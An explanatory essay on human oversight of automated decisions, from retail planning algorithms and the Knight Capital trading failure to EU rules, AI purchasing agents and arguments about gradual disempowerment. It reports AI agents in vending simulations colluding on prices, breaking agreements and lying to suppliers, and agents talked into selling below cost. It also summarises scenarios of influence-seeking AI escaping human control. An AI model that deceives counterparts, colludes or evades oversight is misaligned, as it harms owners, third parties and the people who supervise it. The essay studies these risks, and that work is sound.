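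Before the company used the algorithm, managers divided decisions into portions that one person could handle. In the researchers' example, they split a quarterly purchase of 500,000 items into 100,000 for each of five teams, then 20,000 for each buyer. Planning each portion took weeks of spreadsheet work. Each buyer had targets for their own portion, so everyone knew whom to ask if the men's jeans sold badly.

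The retailer's data scientists built a tool that recommended a plan within seconds. A buyer entered the number of items, the measure to maximize and any constraints, such as making 10% of the clothes red. The data scientists tested the constraints in the tool rather than arguing about them, and buyers discovered that some of their intuitive rules lowered the predicted results. The buyers put up little resistance, possibly because they still chose the final plan and had joined a company known for using data.

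The difficulty came when the data scientists ran the tool for several buyers' portions at once because the combined plan was predicted to perform better than the separate plans added together. Suppose, with invented numbers, a denim buyer and a knitwear buyer each have a target of 60%, and the company sends each item to one customer.

| | Items sent | Keep rate | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plans, denim | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
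| Separate plans, knitwear | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Combined plan, denim | 8,000 | 55% | 4,400 |
| Combined plan, knitwear | 12,000 | 70% | 8,400 |

Customers keep 12,800 items under the combined plan instead of 12,000. But the denim buyer now misses the target because the plan gives up some denim sales for knitwear, and it would be unfair to blame the buyer for that.

The manager of the plus-size team agreed to try planning for the whole team, with no targets for individual buyers. Managers and data scientists recognised that this would change who was accountable for what. A year later the company still hadn't reorganised the department, so the study can't show whether responsibility became less clear. The gains from combined planning were also predictions. A team could be jointly accountable for its results, as many teams are, but its members would need to understand why the tool had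 chosen one combination over another.

In other organisations, algorithms have shifted responsibility towards the people who use them. Poiroux's *Disengagement through Algorithms*, which draws on 40 interviews about six European projects, found that those who introduced the tools did so to withdraw from prescribing decisions themselves, leaving users to choose. This can work well if users have the knowledge and authority to choose well, but in the extreme case of Horizon they had neither.

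### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial regulators have tried to prevent such gaps by requiring firms to control their trading software and to name people who answer for it. The best-known test of such rules came on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

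Knight's software split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this too, and a counter stopped it once the parent order was complete.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop.
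3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.
4. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
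5. At 9:30 the market opened. Orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer received the count.
6. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold, and lost more than $460 million. This also affected other investors, because prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the trading. A group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

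Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit.

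But a person could have stopped the trading long before 45 minutes had passed. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians tried to repair the program while it was still trading.

### What the trading rules demand

American law already required Knight to prevent this. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and the main requirements took effect in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above set credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must describe the controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

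Knight did much of the paperwork. Its compliance staff listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't ask what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without looking for similar ones. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed theirs. Nobody noticed that his certificate mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

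In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the risk of losing its own money had given the firm a much stronger reason to be careful than the fine did.

The European Union's rules, which have applied since 2018, are more specific about how a firm must be able to intervene. Under the directive known as MiFID II and a 2017 regulation that fills in the details, a firm that trades by algorithm must:

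- set limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages it sends
- have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders
- test algorithms before use, and have a person designated by senior management authorise each new system or substantial update
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
- employ enough staff who understand the systems, and give compliance staff direct contact with someone who can use the kill function.

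If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must also shut down automatically until a designated member of staff restarts it. Software enforces the limit because people are too slow, but a person decides whether it is safe to resume.

At its average pace, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades and taken on $12 million of unwanted positions before an alert at five seconds. That would have been a serious mistake, but tiny compared with what happened. A limit on repeated orders might have stopped Power Peg sooner if Knight had applied it where orders left the faulty program.

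### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends the idea of human intervention well beyond finance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output
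- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Castleton and the other subpostmasters had no such authority, so a comparable rule for accounting software might have helped them. The Act wouldn't have helped, because Horizon was conventional software, not an AI system.

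Article 14 isn't yet in effect. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The European Parliament approved the delay in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, start in 2028.

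Ordinary supply chain planning almost certainly falls outside Article 14 even then. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* lists eight areas of stand-alone high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Critical infrastructure covers only AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, so it does not include food distribution.

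The law that postponed Article 14, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". It explains that the term excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, which is a fair description of most replenishment software. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) likewise describe the high-risk category as limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

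Some related software could still be covered, because the employment category includes AI that assigns tasks according to workers' individual behavior or traits. A European warehouse tool that assigned individual workers to stations based on their past speed might be covered, but one that only calculated how many people each station needed probably would not be.

The exclusion makes sense for a single late delivery of toothpaste, but it is harder to justify for the combined effect of ordering software across a country's supermarkets. The Act classifies a system by its intended use, not by how many companies depend on it, so an algorithm could order most of a country's food without the law requiring anyone to be able to override it.

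### Whether a duty to supervise preserves the ability

A legal duty gives people a reason to check, which the earlier model can express. Let F be the penalty that a checker expects for missing an error. Checking is then worthwhile for that person when

p × d × (L + F) > c.

With an error rate of 1%, a 50% chance of catching an error, a loss of $200 and a cost of $4 per check, the penalty F must exceed $600. If the checker has lost skill and catches only one error in ten, F must exceed $3,800. A high enough penalty can therefore bring back checking after skill has eroded, but the checker will still miss nine errors in ten. People might also practise to avoid the penalty, provided they expect someone to discover their mistakes.

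The accountants who forgot how to do the work their software did were legally responsible for the reports they didn't check, but they faced no consequences while the reports were correct. Knight's executives had signed statements about controls, but signing them didn't lead anyone to examine the program that failed. In both cases, people could produce the required report or certificate without being able to do the work behind it.

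Subpostmasters faced the harshest liability, but it gave them no more power to investigate Horizon. The threat of prosecution may have hidden faults, because some subpostmasters paid shortfalls from their savings or signed accounts they knew were wrong. People are less likely to report a fault if they will be the first suspect.

The trading rules probably do more to preserve people's ability to intervene, but mainly their ability to stop the system. Stopping it takes much less skill than judging whether each of 1,500 trades a second makes sense, and a firm can rehearse it. It is also fairly safe, because a firm that sends no orders usually loses business but doesn't create new positions. A supermarket that stops its ordering software soon has empty shelves unless someone can order another way, so a planning system needs a working fallback as well as a stop button.

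Lawmakers could require proof of skill. To keep flying, airline pilots must regularly show in a simulator that they can handle failures. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and the related duty to assign competent people don't require anyone to show that they can work without the AI. The EU has also relaxed the Act's one training duty that applies to AI of every kind, including planning software. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The EU's reason was that a strict duty didn't suit every company and added to the cost of compliance.

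These cases show how a duty to supervise can fail, but not how often it succeeds, because official reports rarely cover firms whose supervisors catch a fault early. A fair test would measure how well supervisors at firms under such a duty find planted errors and work without the software, and compare them with similar people at firms without the duty.

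## AI agents that buy, plan and negotiate

The ordering software in the earlier cases proposes a quantity that somebody may be able to change. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and placing an order, without a person approving each one. Software suppliers now sell agents for planning and purchasing, and a few small shops let agents make nearly every business decision. Large companies seem more cautious, though much of the public information comes from the software suppliers.

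### How an agent differs from a replenishment algorithm

An agent is usually a language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it look things up, send messages or change records. The model receives a goal, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes or stops to ask a question. The research firm Gartner (2025) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies based on stock levels, expected demand and market conditions.

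Suppose a supplier emails to say that a fire will delay 1,000 cartons by two weeks. A replenishment algorithm won't react until somebody changes the delivery date in its data. An agent could do the following:

1. It reads the email and looks up which products need the cartons.
2. It checks the stock and calculates that the company will run out in six days.
3. It asks three other suppliers for quotes.
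4. It offers the cheapest one a larger order in return for a lower price.
5. It places the order and corrects the delivery date in the planning system.

An agent that reads suppliers' emails has some of the information that only planners used to have, but not what planners learn over the phone or in a shop.

Agents are also harder to check. If the agent misread the email in step 1, a person who sees only the final order may find nothing wrong. And an offer the agent makes in step 4 could commit the company before there is an order to approve.

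### How much agents do so far

Gartner predicts that by 2030, only 5% of organisations that automate some of their supply chain planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously (Gibson, 2026, *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*). Gartner also surveyed 243 senior leaders in November and December 2025 at organisations with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. Of these organisations, 83% had spent at least $3 million on automating planning.

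The forecast depends heavily on what counts as a decision, which Gibson doesn't define. Morrisons' software made 13 million ordering decisions a day in 2017, and Alibaba's algorithms now order everything the company sells directly on Tmall. If each order counted as one decision, many retailers would have passed 10% years ago. Gartner may be counting types of decision instead. It expects replenishment to be easier to automate than decisions about warehouse networks or stock policy.

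Gartner's other forecasts sound much bolder. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of supply chain disruptions would be resolved without human intervention by 2031. A month later, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of enterprises using supply chain software would have adopted agent features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. A company can adopt such features and use them very little, so the adoption prediction fits the cautious forecast. The prediction about disruptions is harder to reconcile with that forecast, unless most disruptions are minor, such as a late lorry. McDaniel (2026) reports that eight in ten executives in another Gartner survey expected autonomous business to be dominant by 2030, but that supply chain executives were unclear about how to achieve it.

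Sellers describe agents that already act by themselves. Dominik Metzger, who runs industry AI at SAP, co-wrote *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* for the World Economic Forum (Gieger and Metzger, 2026). The article describes agents that can detect a disruption, compare responses and carry one out within minutes, inside limits that the company sets. In this arrangement, people validate critical decisions and, at first, check the agents' proposals. The agents get more autonomy as the record of checked decisions grows. Amazon automated its buying in much the same order, with advice first and automatic orders later.

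Blue Yonder's agents are moving from pilots into everyday use, according to *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* (Wilson, 2026), which draws on interviews with two of the company's executives. The executives said they were removing steps that no longer need a person's confirmation, but it is unclear which steps. In November, *Blue Yonder CEO on the future of supply chain AI* (Mills, 2026) described the company as still developing its first specialised models for warehouse problems such as stock shortages.

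Adobe is a more specific example among large companies, although it too comes from a seller. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Adobe uses Anthropic's programming agent to build and check pages of prices and promotions for more than 90 countries. The agent works without approval of each step, and engineers review the finished pages. This is a much more limited task than choosing the prices. To judge the sellers' broader claims, an outsider would need to know how many orders agents place without approval and how many of those orders people later correct. Neither SAP nor Blue Yonder appears to have published these figures.

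### Shops run by language models

In 2025 Anthropic, working with the AI-testing company Andon Labs, had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent managed the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to control discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Making the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times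 before quoting them helped much more than adding the chief executive.

People stopped several of the worst mistakes:

| Mistake | Who stopped it |
|---|---|
| Preparing to fix a price for 400 lb of onions in January, a type of contract that a 1958 US law bans | Another employee |
| Offering an employee work as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | Another employee |
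| Announcing that an employee had been elected chief executive | The project's overseers |

Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay for goods, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. That safeguard might not have stopped the onion contract, because the customer would be the one buying the onions. The shop would pay the difference if the price rose above $0.65 a pound, and at $0.90 it would have owed $100.

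The shop also had unusually attentive customers, many of whom were trying to find its weaknesses. An ordinary purchasing department can't count on having a colleague who knows the law on onions, and not all customers point out mistakes. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

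Models have improved a great deal since then. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers overcharge, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

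A high bank balance doesn't show an owner how the model earned the money. In another version of the test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. Price agreements between competitors are illegal in the United States, so the owner of a real business could have ended up in court.

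Both reports give Opus 5's winning result as $11,182. That is also its average in the test without competitors, so the figure may come from the wrong test. One report calls it profit, although it includes the $500 the model started with.

None of these tests shows what would happen if every company in a supply chain used an agent. The beer game, a classroom exercise about the bullwhip effect, is designed for that question. A shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery each see only the orders they receive. Suppose demand rises from 100 cases a week to 110, and each of the four raises its own orders or output by twice the increase it sees, so that it can rebuild its stock. The shop orders 120, the wholesaler 140 and the distributor 180, and the brewery makes 260. The brewery's output has risen by 160% after a 10% rise in demand. Gieger and Metzger warn of a related problem, in which companies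 with similar data and software all turn to the same suppliers at once.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines whose agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people helped with ordering and restocking on request. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers a Stockholm café where the company gave an agent a lease, a budget and full operating authority.

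At a shop in San Francisco, Andon Labs' agent also manages human staff, and in August 2026 it decided to fire one of them. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees little purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. According to Slashdot, a reporter who visited in September found no customers and fast-growing losses. These businesses show how much authority an owner can give an agent, but their results are weak evidence about a large company's supply chain.

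### When a person takes over

The best evidence on supervising agents at work comes from a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer-service workers in August 2024. Taobao had 302 of them supervise an agent that answered routine enquiries while they continued to answer harder ones. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Workers typically had about three chats open at once.

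Software monitored the agent's chats and called in the supervisor when a problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed upset. Supervisors could also take over whenever they wanted. The table compares the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from the start. Customers gave ratings from one to five, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within a week.

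| Reason for takeover | Share of agent's chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a technical problem | 44% | +19% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected an upset customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor decided to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −65% | no clear change | −0.86 |

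Software prompted about four-fifths of the takeovers, so the supervisors were mostly responding to alarms. Many dissatisfied customers never set off an alarm. When each fall in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, roughly two-thirds of the total comes from chats that nobody took over. The customers in those chats didn't come back more often than usual, so the agent had probably solved their problems. Wang and colleagues think they disliked the way the agent communicated.

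After an alarm about an upset customer, supervisors replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that supervisors saw little hope of rescuing the chat by then, and that stepping in earlier works better. This is plausible, but Taobao assigned workers at random without randomizing which chats were taken over. The software flagged these chats because they were going badly, so they would compare poorly with ordinary chats even if the supervisor had improved them. Pay may also have mattered, since workers earned a quality bonus on the harder chats but apparently only a fixed rate for each routine one.

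Ratings rose slightly, by 0.09 points, for the enquiries that supervisors still answered themselves, probably because they could give these more attention. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no clear change in quality. The agent handled only a small share of the work, and the experiment lasted 17 days, too short to show any loss of skill. Wang and colleagues expect that people who only supervise might gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems.

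The timing of an override probably matters in purchasing too. A buyer who takes over after an agent has accepted a supplier's terms has fewer options than one who steps in beforehand.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Programmers have more experience supervising agents than almost anyone else. Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and until August 2026 it normally asked permission for each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares new and experienced users. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. In a third study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one of the permission requests they saw with a clearly dangerous command.

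| Measure | At first | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users approved everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% | Anthropic |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% | about 9% | Anthropic |
| Reviews that approved agents' code | 27.9% | 42.4% | Yu and colleagues |
| Comments per review of agents' code | 1.01 | 0.79 | Yu and colleagues |
| Dangerous commands that testers blocked | about 17% | about 5% | Anthropic |

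A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. In the last row, "later" means after at least 50 other requests in the same session.

Anthropic interprets the first two rows as users changing their method with experience, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But people who approve everything automatically have few other ways to intervene, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction. Others happened because the agent was slow or had already done enough. The experienced users may also have been different from the start. They had signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day.

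In Yu and colleagues' study, approval of agents' code rose while approval of people's code fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, again finds rising approval for agents, but no clear trend for people. Yu and colleagues suspect that the reviewers in their study were approving agents' code out of habit, partly on the evidence that they wrote fewer comments. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the study didn't measure the code's quality, so the reviewers' growing trust may have been justified.

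The planted commands are more informative because the right answer is known. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%, and missed six that testers caught. Using both would have stopped 943, so human approval would have added about half a percentage point. The earlier cost-of-checking example used a check that catches half of errors, and one that catches 13.6% is worth about a quarter as much.

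Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. Its testers had no projects of their own to protect, so real users might be more careful, but real users approve 97% of requests to run a command, and in mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task. A plan gives them more to judge than a single command does, and they see far fewer plans than command requests.

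Supervision therefore doesn't have to weaken when people approve fewer actions. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions an agent takes are harmful. Someone who reviews every action but catches only 5% of the harmful ones will stop one harmful action in every 2,000 actions. Someone who reads the plan, watches progress and stops two harmful actions in every 1,000 will stop four times as many, with far fewer approvals. The interruption figures don't show whether experienced users do this well, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions they stopped or missed.

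Interrupting also works best when people can undo the agent's actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but almost half of all the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version. A buyer may not be able to withdraw an accepted offer, so requiring approval before the agent commits the company is more useful in purchasing than in software engineering.

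A buyer could approve a plan that names the suppliers the agent may contact, the highest price it may accept and the total it may commit, and software could enforce those limits. The limit on the total matters because an agent can commit a large sum through many small orders. If it needs approval only for orders above $5,000, it can place 100 orders of $4,900 and commit the company to $490,000 without approval.

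## The argument that people could gradually lose control of an AI-run economy

A buyer who sets an agent's spending limit still decides what the agent may do. The fear behind gradual disempowerment is that, even without an AI system seizing power, people in one firm after another could sensibly choose to delegate and find decades later that they had little say over what the economy produced or for whom.

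### Three accounts of how it could happen

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, begins by arguing that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as reducing reported crimes, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. A system scored on reported crimes can do just as well by discouraging people from reporting crimes as by preventing them.

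Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. In his scenario, as the economy grows more complex, machines take over that job too, and people must again judge them by something measurable. Investors still own profitable companies on paper, but their advisers mislead them about how much influence they have. Because people really are getting richer, they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

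The essay's second half describes a more sudden loss of control. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. These systems would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack set off so many automation failures at once that people couldn't recover. In a quieter version, military leaders find that an order they give has no effect.

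Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which competition between firms leads people to lose control of the economy. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers let it run their departments. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from other firms. Goods become very cheap, but board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the web uses up farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

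Critch tells several versions of this story. Firms automate managers first in one and engineers first in another, and banks either automate too or are left behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards cheaper and faster production, whoever moves first. Making one company's AI safe would therefore not be enough, and Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which gave the idea its name, extends the argument from the economy to culture and government. Institutions in all three have served people partly because they needed people's work and thought. That reason weakens if machines can replace people in nearly every role, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in the others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds an earlier stage in which people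 compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

### The argument in five steps

The three accounts differ in detail, but a common argument runs through them:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at economic decisions.
2. Firms that keep people in the loop lose ground to firms that don't.
3. People take less part in the economy and lose the leverage that this gave them.
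4. People lose the ability to judge the results or reverse them.
5. Harms accumulate or become irreversible without any sudden takeover.

Randomised trials like those in retail are the best evidence on whether AI makes better decisions than people, as long as they last long enough to include unusual conditions. The claim gains support if human corrections add less with each generation of software, and loses it if people keep adding value, as the merchants did in the later car-parts trial.

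Showing that automation is profitable isn't enough to support the claim about competition. It also matters a lot whether keeping people in charge slows a firm's growth every year or imposes a one-time cost. Suppose a supervised firm and an automated one start out the same size, and the automated firm grows by 8% a year. If supervision slows growth every year, the supervised firm keeps falling further behind, whereas after a one-time cost it could also grow by 8% a year and stay the same proportion smaller.

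| Cost of supervision | Supervised firm's share of the two firms' combined size after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 3 points of growth every year | 20% |
| Half a point of growth every year | 44% |
| A tenth of the firm's initial size, once | 47% |

Long-run market shares would therefore be better evidence than one year's profits. A legal duty to supervise, like the one for automated trading, would weaken the claim if it imposed the same cost on every competitor.

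Work gives people leverage because they can strike, resign or talk to a journalist, and because a government that relies on income tax needs people to have incomes. But pensioners have none of the leverage that comes from work, and many governments still take great care not to upset them. Job losses alone would therefore not show that people had lost leverage. Better evidence would be whether governments and companies become less responsive to people they no longer need. Countries whose governments rely on oil revenue offer one comparison, although they differ from other countries in many ways.

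Skill tests would help to show whether people can still judge the results. A researcher could give boards or regulators reports containing planted faults and record how many they find. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and get worse at it each time they bypass it. Something similar happened on a small scale at the Finnish accounting firm, which later recovered.

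People may be able to judge a result without being able to reverse it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers, which would then be doing almost everything in the world. If the AI workers opposed a return to the old arrangement, people could not bring it about, however well they understood the problem. Evidence about whether automation can be reversed would include how long organisations take to go back to working without their software, and whether that time grows with each year of automation.

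The claim that harms become irreversible is the hardest to test, because by the time anyone could confirm it, it would be too late to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. A decade of bad decisions that people later undid would not meet that standard.

Someone can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is about 33%. But most of the steps can be partly true, and a partial loss of control could still be serious.

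### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes some of the fullest objections. Davidson argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Human customers would have most of the money, so companies would still have to sell what people wanted. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, adds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

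Automation by itself doesn't transfer ownership. A fully automated firm can pay its profits to shareholders as an ordinary one does, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of how the owners lose out.

Davidson accepts that few people own much capital, so power could become extremely concentrated. But Davidson guesses that a world where AI does as people intend but all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. People with no shares and no job could still lose power if it became that concentrated.

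One of the paper's authors replied below the notes that property rights and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. People who live on investments depend on that state more than people who can work. According to another reply, pensioners may starve without their pensions, while workers who lose their savings can still earn a living.

The author also compared future owners to the British monarch. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually and quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real control, but it's poor evidence that control is lost peacefully.

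In a similar dispute over customers, the paper argued that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape demand. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing that culture. He also argued that people who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

### Does competition weed out bad automation?

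A firm whose software orders the wrong goods loses money, and a rival with better software or better planners can take its customers. Competition might therefore preserve human judgement wherever it is worth having. Critch acknowledges that competitors have sometimes raced to improve their standards, and that this probably varies by industry.

Competition pushes a firm to prevent only the losses it bears itself. Suppose automating a decision saves a company $10 million a year, and the resulting errors cost it $2 million and cost other people $30 million. The company gains $8 million while society loses $22 million, and a rival that refuses to automate falls behind. The Post Office had even less reason to correct its Horizon accounting software, because it gained money when subpostmasters paid for shortfalls that did not exist.

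Courts and regulators can make a company pay for such harm if they can trace it. In Critch's story they can't, partly because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting very cheap goods. Legal action may also come too late, since a company whose system saves money for nine years and fails disastrously in the tenth may have put more careful rivals out of business by then.

### AI that supervises AI

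Davidson argues that handing decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its developers or users intend, could be very good because people are often selfish and incompetent. If AI becomes far more capable than people, keeping them in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands showed that AI can already be a better checker than a person in some settings.

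Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AIs could research the problem, and each improvement would make them more helpful with the next one. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage this work, the danger would be the more familiar one that AI seeks power.

One reply concerns whose intentions the AI would follow. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution, with officials merely approving its decisions. If it instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. The paper's author thinks leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them, so the disagreement is partly about how much control leaders have today.

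Another reply is that even if safer AI exists, competition could lead firms to choose a less carefully supervised system that is faster or cheaper. Christiano also argues that a supervisor must understand more than the system it watches. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, its supervisor must therefore be AI too, and the same training could make that supervisor seek influence.

### Better advice

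Even if people make poor decisions on their own, they could ask AI where those decisions would lead. Davidson finds it hard to see how a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies, each with a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser, would let themselves lose control. They would have strong selfish reasons to cooperate, and AI could help them do so.

But one reply pointed out that political leaders today regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers. They might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for life and their AI takes over afterwards. Davidson tried to make the strongest case against their own view by imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies, whose customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. The companies gradually stop selling more truthful AI because it makes them look bad. Davidson found this more convincing than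 expected, but still unlikely on such a scale. AI has to be accurate where people can check it, and that honesty may carry over to questions they can't check.

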